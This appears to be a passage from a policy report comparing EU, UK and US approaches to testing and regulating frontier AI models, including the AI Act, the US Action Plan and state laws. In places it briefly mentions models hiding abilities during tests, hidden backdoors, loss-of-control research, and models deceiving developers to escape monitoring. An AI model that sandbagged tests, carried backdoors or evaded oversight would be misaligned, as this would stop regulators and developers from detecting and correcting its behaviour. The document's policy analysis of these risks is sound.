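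Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the AI Office by some other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, but it still had to evaluate any of its models that the Act covered.

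### The AI Office's powers

The Commission could not enforce companies' duties for the first year, because its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not settle whether the company is complying, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

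If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk, and can have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing to give access for an evaluation, so the AI Office, unlike its British counterpart, does not depend on voluntary cooperation.

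Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. The Act also applies largely to models placed on the EU market, and mostly leaves out those a company uses only for its own internal processes. This exclusion is a growing problem because some of the behaviour that worries evaluators now appears during development, months before release.

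### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main change was a delay to the rules on "high-risk" systems, which are uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late. Under the proposal, the rules would start once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

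In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to keep the two later dates but make them fixed, so that companies would know when the rules would begin. They wanted the amendments to become law before the original start date of 2 August.

Civil-society groups attacked the package as a rollback of digital rights, and the delay does postpone protection for people denied a job or a loan by an AI system. The delay matters much less for frontier models, because the Commission left the 10^25 threshold and the four systemic-risk duties unchanged. The Commission also proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as chatbots. This makes sense, since the same office would see both the model and the product, but it would add work to an office that has only just begun enforcing its existing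 rules.

### Expertise and legal power compared

The seven questions bring out the differences between the two systems as they stood in late 2026, leaving aside the British cyber amendment.

| Question | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Models that developers agree to share | Models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk |
| Who tests? | The institute, in addition to the developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code; the AI Office may test too |
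| By what right of access? | Agreement | Legal power, backed by fines |
| When? | Before and after release | Developers test throughout the model's life; the AI Office has no fixed point |
| With what consequence? | Advice to the developer | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or fines |
| Who sees the result? | The developer and government; the public sees some findings | The AI Office; the public sees some summaries |
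| With what money and deadline? | £240 million; no date for legal powers | EU budget; dates set in law |

The case for the British system is that skilled government testers examine models before release, which the EU's statute does not guarantee. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, developers also work with the institute to strengthen their safeguards in response to its tests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a 40-fold improvement in safeguards. The institute's work may have contributed to this, although the companies had their own reasons to improve them.

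The weakness of the British institute's reviews is that it cannot require companies to take part. Careful developers benefit from a free expert review and have little to fear from it, but those that are careless or in a hurry have the most reason to stay away. The British government therefore knows most about the companies most willing to be examined.

The great advantage of the European system is that it applies equally to willing and unwilling companies. Because the duties are in a statute, they also survive a change of commissioner or a company changing its mind. But the AI Office has held its powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how well it uses them. It may also lack the staff it needs. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff in five units, only one of them devoted to AI safety. The British institute has more than 100 technical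 staff working on that subject alone. Without officials who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one, the office would struggle to challenge a developer's report, however large the possible fine.

Industry objects that the European rules are too heavy. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. British critics of regulation argue that it can delay or prevent access to new models. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs the newest ones quickly to find and fix software flaws before attackers do. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

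Those figures support a milder conclusion than Smith's. Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must have delayed the British releases, and the same causes probably explain some of the European delays. The comparison also counts every delay as harmful, so the 11% would include a month spent fixing a dangerous fault just as it would a month of pointless paperwork.

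## What the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 says about evaluation and risk

The US plan came out six months after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required frontier developers to report their safety tests to the government. The White House did not restore that requirement in the plan. It assigned many testing tasks to CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, and left CAISI to agree the terms with developers.

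### Origin and legal weight

Trump commissioned the plan through Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days to write a plan for achieving this, but did not ask them to include tests of advanced models.

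The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) gave the public until 15 March to comment. The plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, according to the formal notice, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). In April, the White House (2025) published the comments, which numbered more than 10,000 and came mostly from individuals. *AI in every home*, by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, counts about 755 from companies, non-profits, academics and other organisations.

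The three advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the plan, and the White House published it on 23 July. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under each heading is a short explanation followed by "recommended policy actions". R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) puts the number of actions at more than 90, while the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103.

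The plan recommends actions but does not require them. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls it a "should" and not a "shall", and the policy tracker AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes it as applying mainly to government. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed three executive orders, which do bind agencies. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the orders covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in the federal government. None of them dealt with testing frontier models. Jenny Marron of IAPS, a think tank that works on AI and national security, asked whether the security measures would get their own orders. She warned that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to choose between tasks.

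### Four actions on frontier models

The plan deals most directly with dangerous capabilities under its second-to-last heading. The White House accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends four actions.

The first action is to evaluate frontier systems for these risks, which CAISI would lead "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. This resembles the partnership sentence that did very poorly on the seven questions, but it specifies a tester and the harms to test for. CAISI would also lead the second action, testing the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The third is to "prioritize" hiring leading AI researchers to work at NIST, CAISI, the energy and defence departments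 and the intelligence agencies. The fourth is to build tests for national security risks and keep them up to date.

The White House gives an unusual reason for testing American models. It argues that because the United States is ahead, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Testing is therefore partly a way to forecast what the security agencies should prepare for. Caleb Withers, one of the plan's annotators in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), welcomed this reasoning, and it is a good reason to test. But testers can make such a forecast from a model that is already on sale. To stop a dangerous release, a government would need the results earlier, and the White House did not specify that CAISI should test models before release.

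The plan also leaves release decisions to the companies. In the section on open-weight models, the White House writes that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". It wants more American open models because businesses and researchers can adapt them freely and they could become the world's standard. None of the five actions in that section is a safety test, although published weights are the hardest kind of release to undo. R Street approves of leaving developers this freedom. Withers points out that a 2024 Commerce Department report found too little evidence to permanently rule out restrictions on open weights, and he thinks the plan arguably doesn't rule them out either.

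### Evaluation as a help to adoption

Most of the actions under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" would help agencies and businesses find out whether AI works well enough to use. The White House describes evaluations there as the way the AI industry measures "performance and reliability", so the section is less about safety testing than its heading suggests.

Under the plan, NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidelines to help each federal agency test AI systems for its own work and for compliance with existing law. NIST would also support the science of measuring models, together with the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they had learned. The Department of Energy and the NSF would invest in testbeds, which are secure real-world settings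 where researchers could test new systems for farming, transport or health care and bring them to market. The Commerce Department would convene the NIST AI Consortium to develop shared measurement techniques.

In the introduction to these five actions, the White House suggests that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. This could matter more than any of the actions, because if a medical or financial regulator used evaluations this way, a poor score could have legal consequences. But the White House suggests only exploring the idea and sets no date, and of the five actions, only the guidelines for agencies resembles this suggestion.

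Ivan Lopez, writing in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), thinks the plan's evaluation ecosystem is a step in the right direction but will succeed only if people act on its findings. In medicine, for example, researchers have proposed better evaluation standards, but many have not adopted them. One systematic review found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used data from the care of real patients. Shared testbeds are not enough, because a model that does well on one dataset can fail in a hospital with different patients. Lopez therefore wants health systems to run trials on their own data before they rely on a model. The plan also calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry and names health care as a sector that has been slow to adopt AI. Lopez fears that hospitals will start using models before evaluating them.

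### The research programme and the hackathon

The White House acknowledges in the plan that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict and hard to use in defence, "where lives are at stake". The plan therefore recommends a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious technology projects, with CAISI and the NSF as partners.

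The programme would cover three fields. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. AI control researchers look for ways to prevent a model from doing damage even if they cannot be sure of its goals. Research on adversarial robustness aims to make models resist inputs designed to make them fail. All three could help with oversight. For example, a model may hide an ability during a test, and a reliable way to examine its internal workings would give testers evidence that does not depend on how it behaves in the test.

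The White House also promised to give these fields priority in a forthcoming national research plan. It did not specify the DARPA programme's size or duration. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) welcome the emphasis on interpretability and propose standard benchmarks, open resources for researchers, and agreements for AI companies and interpretability groups to examine critical systems together. Joe O'Brien of IAPS would add problems that companies neglect, such as how large numbers of AI agents interact.

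A separate action calls for a hackathon, an event at which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". Five federal bodies would organise it with academic partners, and none has the lead. The idea is sound, because outsiders often find faults that a company's own testers miss. But the White House did not explain whose systems the academics would test, or whether a developer would have to fix any faults they found.

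### Incidents and warnings

The plan also prepares for AI failures that disrupt critical services. NIST, including CAISI, would work with AI and cybersecurity companies to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" they take to a site. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes playbooks for federal agencies to follow after a breach. New versions of these playbooks would require an agency's security chief to consult its AI and privacy officials, and CAISI, as appropriate.

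The Department of Homeland Security would work with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). As IFP describes it, a bank or power company would report an attack that used AI, or a flaw it had found, and the center would alert the others. The department would also advise companies on how to deal with AI-specific weaknesses, and federal agencies would share vulnerabilities they knew about.

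These arrangements would mostly help organisations that use AI or suffer attacks. Unlike the European code of practice, the plan does not call for developers to report serious incidents involving their own models. Hugging Face could have used such a centre to warn others about the 2026 intrusion into its systems, which began in a test of OpenAI's models, but the plan would not have obliged OpenAI to report it to anyone.

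Two specialists supported the plan's incident measures but considered them inadequate. Morgan Peirce of CNAS called them "welcome but insufficient" because they concentrate on sharing information. She wants government and industry to write joint playbooks and rehearse AI emergencies. Christopher Covino of IAPS is more concerned with who would take charge if an AI failure hit several industries at once. He proposes a coordination group like the one the government already uses for major cyber incidents.

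### Tests of Chinese models

The White House gives CAISI two tasks concerning Chinese models. The first, under a heading on free speech, is to study how far the models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The second, in the passage on national security risks, is to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems that American companies and infrastructure use. These flaws include backdoors, which are hidden features that change what a system does when it receives a secret signal.

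Censorship is easier to test for than backdoors, since an evaluator can ask a model about forbidden subjects and read the answers. A backdoor may activate only in response to a signal that the evaluator does not know, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. IFP describes testing for backdoors as an open research problem. Michael Depp of CNAS supported the censorship evaluations and wanted the government also to help companies and hobbyists release versions of the same models with the censorship trained out.

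CAISI can often test Chinese models more easily than American ones, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and can be tested without a company's consent. The White House also asks CAISI to publish its findings only for Chinese models. The public could therefore learn more from the government about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models they use.

### Verbs, deadlines and money

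The table shows who leads each measure and what the White House asks them to do.

| Measure | Lead | Verb in the plan | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | "evaluate", in partnership with developers | None |
| Test adversaries' AI systems | CAISI | "evaluate and assess" | None |
| Recruit AI researchers | None named | "prioritize" | None |
| Build national security tests | None named; CAISI takes part | "build, maintain, and update as necessary" | None |
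| Guidelines for agencies' own tests | NIST, including CAISI | "publish" | None |
| Measurement science | NIST, Energy, NSF and others | "support" | None |
| Meetings on evaluation | CAISI | "convene" | At least twice a year |
| Testbeds | Energy and NSF | "invest" | None |
| Interpretability, control and robustness research | DARPA | "launch" | None |
| Hackathon | None named | "coordinate" | None |
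| AI incident response standards | NIST, including CAISI | "partner" | None |
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security | "establish" | None |
| Evaluations of Chinese censorship | CAISI | "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish" | None |
| Screening of DNA orders | None named | "require" | None |

The plan is much clearer about which institutions are responsible for these measures than about when they must act. Most measures have an obvious lead institution, and CAISI appears 17 times by IAPS's count. Trump's order gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan, but they set no deadlines for carrying out these measures, and the only schedule they included was for meetings.

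None of the measures comes with a budget. Steidler notes in *Five Things to Know from Today’s White House AI Action Plan* that the plan does not call for large federal appropriations. Among supporters, Koopman and Chilson urged legislators in *Trump’s AI Action Plan needs support from Congress* to appropriate funds and write laws, and Stephenson and colleagues warned that the plan would remain "aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines".

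In 2026 IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do its full share of the work, when it had roughly $15 million. With $26 million, the centre could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, but it could not join the DARPA programme or help run the hackathon. IFP wants CAISI to have more money, so its estimate is partly advocacy, but it publishes its method and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies. The estimate may be too low, because IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, and the leading models of 2026 have already reached the ceiling of one of Britain's cyber test suites.

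The plan leaves several of the seven questions unanswered. It does not define "frontier AI systems" by computation, ability or anything else, so a developer cannot tell whether its model is one. It gives CAISI no right to see a model, with or without its safeguards. It also does not specify what should happen if a test shows that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. In July 2025 that depended mainly on the company's own safety policy. For example, Anthropic applied its policy when it launched Claude Opus 4 by turning on stricter protections against misuse for weapons as a precaution, according to its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

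The Action Plan cannot itself create a legal duty, and CSET notes that its proposals keep to tools the federal government already has. But the White House could have asked Congress for a law or used the president's existing powers. Biden based his reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Action Plan mentions once, as a way to pay for manufacturing technology.

### The stricter rule for DNA orders

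The White House took a much firmer position in the plan's section on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and verifies the customer's identity. Someone who used an AI model to design a pathogen might still have to get past this screening to make it.

The plan recommends that the government require every institution with federal research funding to use nucleic acid suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. It also asks for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that a customer turned away by one company could not simply go to another.

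This recommendation imposes a duty on a group that officials can identify, and it does not rely on promises alone. But its main requirement has no lead agency or deadline, and it would not cover a private laboratory that takes no federal money. Enforcement has also made little visible progress. By late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no new government-wide mechanism to replace the 2024 framework, under which suppliers attest to their own screening.

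There are reasons to treat DNA suppliers more strictly than AI developers. DNA screening checks orders against known threats, whereas *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) describes the science of evaluating AI as "still in its infancy". The government also funds much of the research that uses synthetic DNA and can attach conditions to that funding. But immature AI tests don't explain why the White House didn't ask for any duty on AI developers. It could have required them to report the tests they already ran, as Biden had, without deciding which tests were good enough. The government is also a large customer of the AI companies, so it could have attached safety conditions to its contracts.

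### Loss of control

The plan does not use the phrase "loss of control" or discuss the alignment of American models, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend. It uses the word "alignment" when discussing workforce spending, allies that match American export controls, and Chinese models that follow the Communist Party line.

In the American plan, the risks that CAISI should look for in American models are mainly those in which a person misuses or attacks the model. This is a change from Biden's order, the British institute's founding paper and the European code, which all covered loss of control or self-replication.

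The omission is not complete. The advisers promise in their introduction to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks", which could cover almost anything. The DARPA programme also includes research on AI control, a field that exists largely because models might act against their developers' wishes. The White House's stated reason for funding it is to make AI dependable enough for the military, but the same research could serve both purposes. An agency with little money could reasonably read its instructions as a reason to leave out tests for deception or self-replication, though the plan does not forbid them.

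Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS attribute this to the plan's central idea of a race with China. They argue that it plays down the possibility that powerful AI outside human control could become a competitor to both countries. They suggest that the two governments could, for example, agree to preserve models that reason in ordinary human language, because people can read that reasoning and notice when something is wrong.

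### Ideological bias and the NIST framework

The White House attached a political condition to federal contracts, under which agencies would buy large language models only from frontier developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump's order on "woke AI" put this into effect the same day. The requirement is the plan's most direct demand on how American companies build their models.

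The condition is hard to apply. Stephenson and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition of a model that meets it. A developer chooses the training data, adjusts the model afterwards and writes its standing instructions, and each choice can affect the model's answers in ways nobody fully understands. Withers thinks "top-down" is the important word. Models often pick up political leanings from their training data without anyone intending it, so the rule would apply most clearly where a developer steered a model deliberately. An official would still need some way to tell deliberate steering from unintended leanings. Withers also notes that a model can hardly give advice on future weather without drawing on climate science, which is politically contested.

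Sorelle Friedler, at Brookings, objects on the principle that companies should decide what their systems may say. She finds the provision "remarkably heavy-handed" in a document that is mostly about removing regulation. The government's best reply is that any customer may choose what to buy, and that a company can keep selling the same model to everyone else. That reply is weaker if the company depends on federal contracts or would rather not maintain a separate version for the government.

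The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress requested in 2020. CSET found that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Nicol Turner Lee, at Brookings, fears that the change will end NIST's work on reducing bias. Stephenson and colleagues call bias in AI a "proven, measurable phenomenon" that can harm people seeking health care, housing or jobs, including those in rural areas. The cuts would not affect tests for weapons or cyberattacks, but they show how easily an administration can change what NIST treats as a risk, because the framework, like CAISI, depends on executive branch decisions.

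### How people received the plan

AI security specialists mostly welcomed the testing measures, partly out of relief. IAPS researchers recalled that CAISI's survival had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, listed the section on frontier models first among his ten highlights, though he thought its value would depend on later orders and agency action. Stephenson and colleagues, of the Federation of American Scientists, found the advice on biosecurity and cybersecurity prudent. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* praises the administration's deregulation and also says the plan recognises a federal role that private companies cannot fill.

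The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praising the plan's focus on the benefits of AI and on removing roadblocks. The White House chose the quotations, so they are poor evidence of what industry as a whole thought. Anthropic supported CAISI's testing and the interpretability research, but it wanted the government to require developers to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities.

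Oscar Delaney of IAPS also thought the plan included too little on openness from American developers. He is concerned about models that companies use internally before anyone outside has seen them, since these may be more advanced than anything an adversary has. He suggests legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, and Congress was already considering a bill to provide it. Other critics wanted more public authority in general. Landry Signé, at Brookings, argued that the plan makes too little use of regulators and puts too little emphasis on accountability. Tom Wheeler, also at Brookings, wrote that companies "should not be allowed to write their own rulebook", although he agreed that crushing regulation would help nobody.

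The argument for relying on partnership, as Britain does, is that it is faster than legislation and keeps developers willing to share. R Street, which favours innovation led by the private sector, praises the plan's close coordination with frontier developers and calls for flexible solutions that fit the risk. In return, the government can offer developers intelligence that, as Janet Egan of CNAS points out, they lack and would need to defend their models against foreign spies. According to NIST, the commerce secretary made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, which spares developers from dealing with several agencies.

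This is a good argument for voluntary testing but a much less convincing one against any duty to report. Anthropic was already working with CAISI when it asked for mandatory reporting, so at least one willing partner did not expect such a rule to damage the relationship. Egan herself thinks security requirements for AI companies may eventually have to be mandatory.

Partnership is fast only if the government has the staff to do the work. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* found it unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations. The plan gives the NSF a part in the testbeds, the hackathon and the interpretability programme, but Raj Korpan of Brookings reported that the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of the foundation's active grants. Stephanie Pell, also of Brookings, doubted that agencies that had just lost so many staff could keep their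 remaining experts, let alone recruit the leading researchers the White House wanted.

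## Deregulation and the dispute over state AI laws in the United States

The first pillar of the US plan opens with a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", where the White House argues that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether federal or state. Trump had already revoked Biden's reporting requirement for frontier developers, so the states soon became the main target. California's is the only state frontier safety law already in force, while New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

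### The five measures and what came of them

The plan's first measure directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, which the office did in September 2025. The second directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and rules, to work with every agency to revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders AI, including guidance and interagency agreements. The results of this review are hard to judge because the White House set no deadline and did not ask for a public list of changes. It also gave agencies no method for weighing a rule's burden on developers against the harm the rule prevents.

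Under the third measure, agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds, and limit funding if the state's rules might make the award less effective. In December 2025 Trump went further in Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. The plan had at least linked the penalty to the grant's purpose, but a law on frontier models has no obvious effect on a state's broadband projects.

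Under the fourth measure, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting networks, would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. In September 2025 it asked whether such laws might "effectively prohibit" telecommunications services, in which case federal law could override them. PYMNTS traces the inquiry to the plan. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced that California had joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing it. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* points out that the FCC had never claimed any authority over AI. The argument that state laws obstruct telecommunications is particularly weak for frontier safety laws, because a duty to report dangerous incidents does little to prevent anyone from running a telephone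 network.

In his December order, Trump also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could create a federal version of California's requirements, though it is doubtful that the FCC has the power to impose one. FedScoop reported that the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, promised to open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes".

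Finally, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would review investigations begun under Biden and its existing orders and settlements. It would try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed product reviews with invented specifics. That case concerned consumer fraud and had little to do with the dangers of advanced models.

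Under Trump's December order, the FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological ends. The FTC suggested that such distortion could be illegal deception and that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that Trump wanted the commission to target state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs".

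The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would decide which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. The two FTC tasks also conflict somewhat, since the White House first asked the commission to reduce AI companies' legal exposure and then asked it to police the opinions in their models' answers. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even if the FTC adopts it, the theory would fit California's frontier law poorly, because that law requires developers to publish and report information but does not prescribe their models' answers.

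In the same part of the plan, the White House promised to leave states free to pass "prudent" laws, so long as these did not hold back innovation too much. It did not define "prudent" or give an example of a prudent law. A state legislator reading the plan in July 2025 could not have told whether a duty to publish safety tests would put the state's funding at risk.

### The failed moratorium and the executive order

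Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation within powers that Congress has given an agency. Congress refused to preempt state AI laws shortly before the plan came out, when the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a large budget bill. The proposed moratorium had been cut from ten years to five before senators dropped it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while keeping laws that help AI, and would have given developers no new federal duties in return.

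Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to pass the measure through the annual defence bill but gave up on that too. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate majority leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and thought a compromise might leave states some areas to regulate.

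On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Besides its instructions on funding, the FCC and the FTC, the order tells the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order to federal agencies does not repeal a state statute, but a state may still weaken its law to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of funds. In that case, no court would have to decide whether the president had the authority.

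### The lawsuits

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its view, Colorado was forcing companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

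Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking the judge to suspend the deadlines because legislators might change the law. The judge protected companies from penalties in the meantime. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the replacement drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could leave the court with nothing to decide.

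Colorado's governor, Polis, had supported the ten-year moratorium in Congress, so he already had doubts about state regulation, and the lawsuit alone does not explain the outcome. Still, the administration got much of what it wanted without a court ruling on its argument.

In August 2026 the Justice Department also supported xAI in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Many people would call that ban prudent, so the filing suggests that the administration's promise to respect prudent laws gives states little protection. Neither case concerned the laws on frontier models, so both are weak evidence of how courts would rule on those laws.

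### What the frontier laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Both laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

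A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. California defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework also has to cover the security of model weights and decisions to use models internally. The internal-use requirement partly fills a gap in the European AI Act, which mostly leaves out models a company keeps for itself.

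When a developer releases a new frontier model, or substantially changes an old one, it has to publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also have to summarise their risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played.

California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. Both states' definitions of an incident include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, a danger the White House action plan does not mention. New York also requires large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

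Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law's main innovation, described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, is a yearly audit by an independent third party that large developers must arrange from 2028.

The table compares the three laws with a federal draft from June 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
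|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26, if the developer's revenue exceeds $50 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |
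| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Not enacted |

None of the three states tests models itself or has to approve them before release. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and face no penalty for its weakness. The laws are useful because outsiders can compare what companies promise with what they do, and because companies can be fined for false or broken promises, which they could not be under the 2023 White House commitments.

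The state fines are small, however. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois can bring a $3 million fine, which is 0.6% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for an AI law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) judged that the recommendations offered little protection. Congress has not passed a law based on them.

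Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It copies much of the state laws' structure, including published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but the reports would go to CAISI instead of state officials. Licensed private auditors would check each large developer's compliance and judge whether its safety measures were adequate. CAISI's director could order extra audits after an incident. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also establish CAISI by statute.

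The draft would give the federal government much more oversight than the action plan had proposed. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI after release, and laws that apply to everyone would remain in force.

This line between development and use would be hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a law on chatbots. A law that controls how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive. But if complying means retraining the model or testing it before release, a court might decide that the law regulates development. The three frontier laws would be the least likely to survive.

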